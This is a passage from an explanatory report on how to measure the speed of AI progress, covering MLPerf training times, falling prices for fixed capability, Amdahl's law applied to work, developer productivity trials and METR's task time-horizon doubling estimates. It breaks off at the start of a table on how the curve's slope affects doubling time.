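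The longest series with fixed hardware comes from Robert Bixby, who ran successive releases of two commercial solvers on 1,892 problems. Airlines and factories use these programs to find the best plan when some quantities, such as the number of aircraft, have to be whole numbers. The total solving time halved about every 13 months for 21 years, so software alone made the solvers several hundred thousand times faster. Hernandez and Brown note that Bixby headed the company that made one of the solvers and had an incentive to show large gains.

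### MLPerf training records

The main current series is MLPerf Training, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. It measures how fast a system trains a model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. Because companies enter systems of very different sizes, each round illustrates how much extra hardware can speed up training. These are results from November 2026 for DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. The times come from IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, a Chinese news report, and multiplying each time by the number of chips gives the chip-hours.

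| Chip | Number of chips | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB300 | 256 | 31.96 | 136 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 137 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 236 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 71 |
| Google Ironwood | 2,048 | 5.03 | 172 |
| Google Ironwood | 4,096 | 2.62 | 179 |
| Google Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 232 |

The largest GB300 system was 23 times faster than the smallest, within a single round and with the same type of chip. That is four and a half halvings, which would take nine years at one halving every two years. Going from 256 chips to 1,024 added almost no chip-hours. The next tenfold increase in chips made training only 5.8 times faster and used 72% more chip-hours.

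Comparing equal numbers of chips shows the effect of newer ones. With 1,024 chips of each type, NVIDIA's new Rubin took about half as long as the GB300 on DeepSeek-V3, the test with the largest gain. NVIDIA (2026) reports gains of 1.4 to 2 times across the seven tests in the round, so a buyer who looked only at DeepSeek-V3 would expect too much on the others.

Software also improved. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports gains on unchanged hardware of about 20% for AMD and 20% to 85% for NVIDIA, depending on the model. In the previous round, in June 2026, NVIDIA listed a record of 2.02 minutes for DeepSeek-V3 on 8,192 GB300 chips. The November record of 1.38 minutes was 1.46 times as fast, equivalent to a halving every nine months, but it used 25% more chips. Dividing by 1.25 leaves a 1.17-fold gain, equivalent to a halving every 22 months. Software probably contributed somewhat more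 than that, because 25% more chips give less than 25% more speed at this scale.

A long series is hard to build from these records because MLCommons keeps changing the tasks. MLCommons (2026) introduced the DeepSeek-V3 test only in June, along with a test based on a smaller model, GPT-OSS 20B. By November it had dropped the largest Llama model and added a test of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. The tests also don't time a model's full training. For GPT-OSS 20B, MLCommons chose what it calls a "representative sliver" of the process to keep down the cost of taking part.

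Even a formal target does not hold quality exactly constant. On the reinforcement learning test, Google's run finished in 18.02 minutes at 76.5% accuracy, above the 69% target. A rival that stopped at 70% would have a shorter time for a worse model.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic measures speed differently, by giving its models code that trains a small AI model and asking them to make it run faster. Anthropic reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. If the original program took 52 minutes, the improved version would take about 17 minutes in May 2025 and about one minute in April 2026. The improved program's running time therefore halved about every 2.7 months.

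The speed-up measures the quality of the finished code, which in this task can be measured by how fast the program runs. People often have this sort of figure in mind when they say that AI is getting faster, but it doesn't show how long the model worked, which might have been ten minutes or ten hours. The speed-up is good evidence that the models became better at optimising code. To measure task-time halving, we would need to know how long each model took to reach the same speed-up, say threefold.

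The speed-up also depends on how wasteful the starting code was. If the original had contained a needless step that doubled its running time, and both models had removed it, the speed-ups would have doubled, to 6 and 104. The 17-fold gap would be the same, so the change over time is more informative than either figure. The speed-up can't keep growing forever, because every program has some minimum running time on a given machine.

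### The price of a fixed capability

For many users, the cost of a result matters more than the time it takes. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, equivalent to halving every 3.6 to 5.2 months.

A price can fall for many reasons, so researchers have to separate the causes, much as they do for time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises how Gundlach and colleagues did this for open-weight models. Cheaper hardware cut prices by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and better algorithms cut them by about 3.2 a year on the science test GPQA Diamond. Algorithms alone would thus halve the price about every seven months, with a 90% interval of four to nineteen months. The estimate covers only a few models over a short period.

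Raw prices have sometimes fallen much faster. Tadepalli cites an Epoch AI analysis in which they fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score required. Prices can fall because sellers cut their profit margins, for example, or because developers spend more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, which shifts part of the cost from the user to the developer.

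Some well-known claims don't hold capability fixed. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says AI is progressing faster than Moore's law* describes Altman's tenfold yearly fall as a fall in the price per token. Developers pay by the token, which is usually a short word or part of one. The article also says the price for ChatGPT fell about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024, much faster than tenfold a year.

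The price per token can fall while the price of a completed task rises. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 1,000 tokens per attempt at a problem and succeeds in 50% of attempts. A newer one costs $2 per million tokens, uses 10,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds in 80%.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Price per attempt | 1 cent | 2 cents |
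| Price per solved problem | 2 cents | 2.5 cents |

The newer model's price per token is one-fifth of the older model's, but each solved problem costs 25% more, so the price of the capability has not fallen fivefold. A user might still prefer the newer model because it solves problems that the older one never could.

Price is also an imperfect guide to time. A provider might process many customers' requests together to keep its chips fully used, which lowers the price but makes each customer wait longer.

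### Tasks that no machine can do yet

A machine that can't do a task has no completion time to halve, so the series of times for a task starts with the first machine that succeeds and leaves out the step from impossible to possible.

Averaging only the tasks a machine completes can make progress look like decline. Suppose a machine can do five of ten tasks, each in one hour. Its successor does those five in half an hour each and also completes three more that take four hours each. The average time per completed task rises from 1 hour to about 1.8 hours, even though every task that both machines can do takes half as long.

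Bixby's solver study used a limit of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, and recorded that figure for any problem a solver had not finished. This keeps every problem in the total, but it makes the weaker solvers look faster than they are. If an old release would have needed a million seconds and a new one takes 3,000, the recorded gain is tenfold, while the true gain is more than 300-fold.

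Hernandez and Brown think that their method misses most algorithmic progress for this reason. Their series starts only after AlexNet reached a score that no earlier system had reached, so it leaves out that advance. They also consider DQN, an earlier program that learned to play video games. Scaling it up until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo used. Nobody ran that experiment, so there is no record of the reduction in computation. Researchers can sometimes estimate such reductions by extending a scaling law, but the estimate depends on the law holding far beyond the data.

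Tadepalli's model of AI research separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. In this model, halving the time for tasks that AI already does raises efficiency but does not change capability. Tadepalli objects to simpler models in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, because they imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

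### Better models that take longer

Reasoning models created a problem for task-time halving because they became more accurate by taking more time. Suppose an ordinary model answers a question in 5 seconds and is right 40% of the time, while a reasoning model takes 2 minutes and is right 80% of the time. Measured by time per answer, AI has become 24 times slower.

The comparison is unfair because the quality differs. A fair comparison would measure how long each model needs to reach 40%. The reasoning model might do so in 4 seconds if its user cut it short. It would then be 20% faster at the old standard and could also reach a new one. Measuring this requires testing each model with several time limits, but benchmark results usually include only one score per model.

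To simplify, Tadepalli treats better quality within a single task as equivalent to lower cost, so a model that writes better code for the same money counts as more efficient. This works for tasks where effort can make up for skill, such as checking a long document for typing errors, which one can do twice. It works less well for tasks such as finding a proof, where many adequate attempts don't add up to an excellent one. He acknowledges that this is the same kind of assumption he criticises in models of research as a whole, but finds it easier to accept for one task.

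### How the choice of task affects the rate

Researchers tend to measure tasks on which there has been plenty of progress. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge this about their own examples, all of which had received heavy investment and seen large, widely recognised gains. They cite Katja Grace's 2013 review of progress in areas such as chess, Go and physics simulation. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware, but advised readers to treat the estimates as optimistic. Fields with fast progress attract attention, and problems on which progress can be measured well may also be easier to improve on.

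This bias raises the reported rate and leaving out new capabilities lowers it, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. The choice of tasks is the main concern for someone who wants to know how fast AI will get cheaper at tasks like image labelling. The missing capabilities matter more to someone who wants to know how much algorithms have contributed to AI as a whole.

The halving time also depends on the size of the task. Tadepalli describes a study in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language-model designs with and without particular improvements. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, equivalent to a halving every ten months, but most of it came from changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computation. Changes that help at any size contributed a factor of only about 2.6, or a halving about every eight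 years. The computation needed for a small training task could therefore have fallen far less over a decade than the computation needed for a large one.

### The fast-thinking dog

Even an accurate halving time may have little to do with intelligence. Walsh makes this point against people who reason that silicon is already faster than the brain and that its lead doubles about every two years. He adapts Vinge's example and says a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He accepts that faster computers have helped AI by letting systems learn sooner and from more data. But human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he doubts a higher clock speed can replace them.

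In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies that most IQ tests are timed, so a faster thinker would score higher. He adds that Intel's 286 processor was too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it were fast enough. He thinks a dog might learn to play decent chess with enough training, because its brain is a neural network much like ours and some people who lack most of their brain tissue have nearly normal abilities. Nobody has had thousands of years to train a dog, and he regards the argument about the dog as speculation until someone can experiment on an accurate simulation of one.

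The point about IQ tests holds only up to a limit. Suppose a person has time for 24 of the 40 questions on a test and could solve 32 with no time limit. Thinking twice as fast could raise her score from 24 to 32, but thinking four times as fast would not raise it further. The 286 example has a similar limit. A processor too slow to transcribe live speech might still transcribe a recording overnight with the same program. A faster processor makes that program useful for conversation, but someone still has to write the program.

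Training is the more serious challenge to Walsh, because a faster machine can gain more of the experience that he says intelligence needs. A machine that runs a thousand times faster can fit a thousand years of practice into one year. Whether the practice helps depends on how the machine learns. Walsh observes that machine-learning systems often reach a level on a task beyond which no adjustment improves them, and extra years of training would not help such a system. Yampolskiy comes close to this view in earlier work that he quotes in the reply. He writes that faster hardware generally speeds a system up, but that making it better at improving itself takes new algorithms.

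## From faster tasks to faster work

Most work is made up of several tasks, and halving the time for some of them does not halve the time for the whole. Take a ten-hour job in which eight hours of the work halve every two years, as in task-time halving, and the other two hours never change:

T(t) = 2 + 8 · 2^(−t/2)

| Years | Part that halves | Fixed part | Whole job | Fixed part's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
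| 0 | 8 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours | 20% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours | 33% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 50% |
| 6 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 67% |
| 10 | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 2.25 hours | 89% |

The job gets four hours shorter in the first two years, but only 45 minutes shorter between years six and ten. It can never take less than two hours.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers with many processors, which speed up only the part of a program that they can share out. Set the original time for the whole job to 1. Let p be the share of that time taken by the part that gets faster, and k the factor by which it gets faster. The unchanged part still takes 1 − p and the faster part takes p/k, so the speed-up of the whole job is:

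S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows without limit, p/k falls toward zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). In the ten-hour job p is 0.8, so the limit is a fivefold speed-up. After ten years the fast part runs 32 times as fast and the whole job 4.4 times as fast. If the fast part took half the original time, the whole job could never run more than twice as fast.

The formula assumes that the parts are done one after the other. If two people worked on them at the same time, the job would take as long as its longer part, which is eight hours at the start and two hours from the fourth year on.

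Claims about the speed of AI often include only the time the model takes to run. Margondai and colleagues make this point about the widely repeated claim that AI models do professional tasks about a hundred times faster than experts, which leaves out the time spent specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into other work. Suppose a model does a ten-hour task in six minutes, but an expert spends an hour writing the instructions and two hours checking the result. The task then takes 3.1 hours in total, so the speedup is about threefold rather than a hundredfold.

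### Tasks that speed up at different rates

In a real job there may be no part that stays completely fixed, only parts that speed up slowly. Suppose six hours of a ten-hour job halve every year, three hours halve every two years, and one hour halves every eight years. The halving time of the whole job at any moment depends on how the remaining time divides among the tasks:

| Years | Whole job | Slowest task's share | Current halving time of the whole job |
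|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 10% | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 3.8 hours | 22% | 1.6 years |
| 4 | 1.8 hours | 39% | 2.2 years |
| 8 | 43 minutes | 70% | 4.0 years |
| 16 | 16 minutes | 95% | 7.0 years |

Each task's halving time stays constant, but progress on the whole job slows down because the tasks that improve fastest come to take up little of the total time. The job's halving time approaches that of its slowest-improving task, which is eight years. Someone who extrapolated from the initial pace would expect the job to take about 9 minutes after eight years, but it actually takes 43.

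### Why a fixed list of tasks goes out of date

These calculations hold the job constant, but people do more of a task when it takes less time. Suppose the ten-hour job is an analyst making eight charts, at an hour each, and then discussing them with a client for two hours. After ten years, a chart takes her less than two minutes. She could go home after 2.25 hours, or keep working ten-hour days and make 256 charts.

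If she does the latter, there are two ways to measure her speed-up. Her old list of tasks, eight charts and a discussion, took 10 hours and now takes 2.25, so she is 4.4 times as fast. Her new list, 256 charts and a discussion, takes 10 hours and would once have taken 258, so she is 25.8 times as fast. The computer scientist John Gustafson answered Amdahl in 1988 with the second kind of calculation, arguing that people with bigger computers take on bigger problems.

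Economists call this the index-number problem, and it arises whenever they compare prices over a period in which people change what they buy. The old list leaves out the benefit of the extra charts, and the new list exaggerates it because the analyst would never have spent 248 hours making 248 more charts. She thinks each extra chart is worth two minutes of her time, but presumably not an hour, so together they are worth between 8 and 248 hours of her old working time, which is too wide a range to give a useful halving time.

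Computing is the classic case. The economist William Nordhaus traced its cost from hand calculation to modern machines, a period over which the uses of computation changed almost completely. A fixed list of additions and multiplications can be priced throughout that period, but it leaves out most of what people now do with computers. A list of today's uses has no meaningful price for 1900 because it includes things that were impossible then, such as streaming a film.

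### Trials with software developers

Software development offers the best evidence on how much task-level gains speed up the whole job. METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. As Tadepalli describes the design, the developers supplied 246 real tasks from their own projects, mostly meant to take two hours or less. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and the developers reported how long it took. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

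METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the earlier trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 hours. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they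 could not easily say how long a task had taken.

The index-number problem affected the trial too. Some developers told METR that they now took on different kinds of tasks, ones that suited AI, so a difference in time need not match a difference in value. METR is considering an experiment in which everyone does the same assigned tasks. That would stop developers from holding back the tasks where AI helps most, but it would measure speed on the assigned tasks rather than on the work developers now choose to do.

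### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period at a single mid-sized software company. It examines 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it is added to the main program. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

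Among the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the starting level. This increase reflects everything that changed at the company over the period, including AI use. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI, at the April 2026 level of use, multiplied output by 1.46.

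Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching about twice its earlier level after nine months. Because developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, He and colleagues are more confident that there was a gain than about its size. Some of their alternative methods gave much smaller average effects, and one found no statistically significant effect.

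The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that people did not respond to the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The result probably overstates what most companies could expect, because this company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories started since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12%, which was not statistically significant.

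Reviewing code became the slow part of the job. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as written by AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month.

### From written code to released software

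A pull request is still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured AI's effect on later stages of software production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who were using AI without a public trace.

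They measure coding activity in commits, which are small bundles of changes that a developer saves with a description. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete code as the developer types, by 140% once developers added agents that work alongside them, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

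Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the loss. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, because those agents cannot release software. The matching figure for commits is therefore 140%. The fall is still steep for any one type of tool. Agents that work alongside developers raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

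Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as review. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero means a stage needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without extra review. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to zero. If the earlier stage's output has a weight of 80% and human effort stays fixed, doubling that output raises the next stage's output by 49%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 71%.

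Release counts can miss increases in output, because a team that publishes a new version every month could put twice as much into each one without releasing more often. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The extra apps may be of low quality, or users may need more time to find them, but the data are insufficient to separate these explanations.

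An earlier step shows a similar gap. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised the quarterly number of code contributions by 3.6%. If all functions took equally long to write and AI cut the time for 29% of them to zero, Amdahl's law would allow a gain of 41%. The estimated gain may be so much smaller because developers still have to check what AI writes, give it mainly the easy functions, or spend much of their time on other things.

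### Cheaper automation and wider automation

The distinction between efficiency and capability matters here because work can speed up through either one. To model how each affects AI research, Tadepalli assumes a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power for running AI systems, and a company that assigns both so as to get the most research done. Below the point where AI's computing power is spread too thinly, research output is:

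R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

L is the number of researchers. X is the amount of work the computers could do, counted in researchers, and it rises with efficiency. Capability α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Beyond that point, output is simply L + X. Tadepalli sets σ to 0.61, a value from a model of AI and the wider economy, because nobody has estimated it for AI research. With 100 researchers, the formula gives these results:

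| | Tasks AI can do | Work AI could supply | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 100 researchers | 200 |
| Capability improves | 90% | 100 researchers | 200 |
| Efficiency improves | 50% | 10,000 researchers | about 550 |
| Both improve | 90% | 10,000 researchers | about 6,800 |

Greater capability alone does not raise output here because the same computing power has to cover more tasks. Greater efficiency alone raises output until the tasks that only people can do become the limit. However efficient AI becomes, output cannot exceed L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), which is about 590 when α is 50%.

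If σ is zero, this ceiling becomes L / (1 − α), which is Amdahl's limit. With 80% of tasks automated, output could grow at most fivefold, as in the ten-hour job. At σ = 0.61 the ceiling is 62-fold, so it depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured. Both ceilings are higher than the 71% gain in the example from Demirer and colleagues' model, because Tadepalli assumes researchers can move from automated tasks to the remaining ones.

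Tadepalli then asks when AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or people. Each advance makes the next one harder to find, so efficiency and the ceiling set by human-only tasks must both more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, whichever grows more slowly determines whether research speeds up.

Tadepalli estimates from past data that each doubling of research effort brings 1.07 doublings of efficiency and 3.45 doublings of the ceiling. Both figures are above one, but the efficiency figure is only just above it and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, both figures were above one 49% of the time, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The model also leaves out the computing power that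 researchers need for experiments, which might hold back progress even if both figures were above one.

### From longer tasks to a larger automated share

No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. He assumes that difficulty depends only on how long a task takes a skilled person, and that a model can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. He also assumes that long tasks become rarer in a regular way, following what statisticians call a Pareto distribution. For a horizon h of more than four hours, the share of working hours that only people can do is then:

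1 − α = constant · h^(−k)

With his estimate of k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. If people still did half of the work, three doublings would reduce their share to 20%, then 8%, then 3%.

The 60% figure is based on little data. Tadepalli fitted k to the 15 tasks in METR's collection with measured human times above four hours, none of which took longer than 18.5 hours. His range for k is 0.52 to 1.87, so a doubling could automate from 30% to 73% of the remaining work. After three doublings, people's share would be 17% if k is 0.52 and 1% if it is 1.87.

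The assumption that longer tasks are harder is also doubtful for research. Choosing which experiment to run may take ten minutes and still be harder for a model than a day of programming. If people made only these short decisions, a longer horizon would not let models take them over, and they would limit the speed of the work just as the two fixed hours do in the ten-hour job.

### Reorganising the work

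The two fixed hours may not stay fixed, though, because once one part of the work becomes fast, people have a reason to redesign the rest around it. Computers in the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only after firms had changed their workflows and trained people in new skills, as He and colleagues point out. Demirer makes a similar argument in Eastwood's article, saying that present workflows belong to a time before AI and recommending smaller teams and more effort on the late stages of a project, such as merging and releasing code.

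The company that He and colleagues studied reorganised its work. As pull requests piled up, it handed much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Managers who had written little code also began to contribute more. A forecast based on Amdahl's law would have been poor if it had treated the time spent on human review in early 2025 as fixed.

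The objection therefore refutes any claim that today's bottleneck sets a permanent limit. But for the total time to keep halving, reorganisation would have to shorten the fixed part as quickly as machines shorten the rest. If a ten-hour job halves every two years, it must take less than 19 minutes after a decade. The part done by machines will take 15 of those minutes, so people would have to cut the other two hours to less than four minutes. A single reorganisation that halved the fixed part would leave the job at an hour and a quarter.

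Reorganisation can also change what the job produces. At the same company, the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The rate at which developers had to undo changes did not rise. This is some evidence that quality held up, but the rate could stay flat even if the code were slowly becoming harder to maintain. Reviewing also teaches developers about each other's code. If the company later needs that knowledge, its developers will have to spend some of the time they saved on review learning it then.

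## Doubling the length of tasks that AI can complete

Tadepalli's estimate of how much research AI can automate starts from METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. "Twice as long" therefore has a definite meaning, unlike "twice as intelligent", but the hours describe the tasks, not the model's intelligence or working speed.

One reason to rank tasks by length, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is that AI agents often seem to have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans also makes different tests comparable. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that no one can forecast how future models will score on ordinary benchmarks, because benchmarks hard enough for those models do not exist yet. A forecaster can still state a time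 horizon in hours before anyone has written the test.

### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 were software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats and write a program to do it. The last seven were research-engineering tasks of eight hours each.

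They then timed more than 800 attempts by skilled people, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the length is two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

Each model attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. If a task had a continuous score, the pass mark was a human level of performance. For each model, a program then found the values of h and β that best fitted the results:

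P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, β is the slope of the curve, and σ is the logistic function used in the Epoch Capabilities Index. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. The formula resembles those of item response theory, except that a task's difficulty is based on how long people take to complete it rather than on the models' results.

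With logarithms to base 2, a slope of 0.6 and a horizon of one hour, the formula predicts:

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the base-2 logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The doubling time is the time the line takes to rise by one unit.

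### The series and its doubling times

The table's value for GPT-2 comes from Kwa and colleagues, and the later values come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last column gives the doubling time between each model and the one above it.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
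| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 7.1 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

Fitting a line to many models gives a steadier estimate than comparing two, but the result depends on the line's start date. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with more tasks, gave a separate doubling time for each of three periods.

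| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Later readings | about 4 months | 8 times |

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January data, estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has recently grown about tenfold a year, or doubled every 110 days. Before 2024, it grew about threefold a year. All these readings show that growth became faster, but they differ a good deal on how much.

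Part of the January change came from remeasuring existing models. METR lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. If one model's horizon falls by 35% and a later model's rises by 55%, the ratio of the later horizon to the earlier one grows by a factor of 2.4, or one and a quarter doublings, although neither model has changed. METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the confidence interval of the old one. This is weaker evidence that the two estimates agree than it seems, because the interval reflects how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the old and new sets overlap substantially.

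The measured doubling time varies by test. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI on fixing software bugs, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspect that the people who estimated task lengths for SWE-bench underestimated how long the easier tasks take. That would stretch the range of lengths and make horizons appear to grow faster.

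Growth is also slower when models must answer without writing out any reasoning. A June 2026 estimate put the doubling time for such answers at 373 days, about three times the four months in later readings of METR's series. If the tasks are comparable, much of the recent growth came from models doing more written work before they answer rather than from gains in what they can do in a single step.

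### The ceiling of the task suite

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model completes and some that it fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. Lee reports that METR's interval for the model's 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Measured from GPT-5's three-hour horizon, the lower end implies a doubling time of eight months and the upper end implies six weeks.

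The statistical method also matters more near the ceiling. In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* described a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Fixing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or less than six weeks of progress at the four-month pace, so the correction was small compared with the uncertainty caused by the shortage of long tasks.

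By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of about 16 hours. METR publishes its measurements on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and considers any above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. It also warns that it may skip some models or measure them late, so a gap in the series doesn't necessarily mean that progress paused.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as more open-ended than the old ones and, by METR's estimates, far longer for people to complete. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than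 at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Adding long tasks raises the ceiling on what a benchmark can measure. But paying several experts to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, so the lengths of the longest tasks are likely to depend more on estimates. Success is also harder to define when a person has to judge the result.

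### How the slope changes the doubling time

A model's success rate and its horizon can give very different impressions of the same improvement. Let r be the yearly gain in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, on tasks of a fixed length. With logarithms of time to base 2, the formula for the horizon gives:

log-odds of success = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

If t and β stay the same, a gain of r in log-odds raises log₂ h by r/β. The horizon therefore doubles r/β times a year, and:

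doubling time in years = β / r

Halving the slope halves the doubling time even if success on every task improves by the same amount. On a flat curve, success hardly depends on length, so a small rise in the curve moves the point where it crosses 50% far to the right.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found such a flat curve in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. From the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks, they chose more than 6,000 that involve text and on which a language model could plausibly save time. They gave examples of these tasks to 41 language models and collected more than 60,000 evaluations from people with relevant work experience. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

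In their data, the log-odds of success are only 0.27 lower for a task ten times as long, a fall of less than seven percentage points from a success rate of 60%. Mertens and colleagues fitted the data of Kwa and colleagues in the same way and got a fall of 1.08. A fall of about 2 would reproduce the gap that Kwa and colleagues report between individual models' 50% and 80% horizons. Dividing these falls by 3.32, the number of doublings in a factor of ten, gives the slopes in this table. Each row assumes the same yearly gain of 0.36 in log-odds, roughly the gain in the workers' evaluations.

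| Slope per doubling of length | Success when a task with a 60% success rate doubles in length | Doubling time of the horizon |
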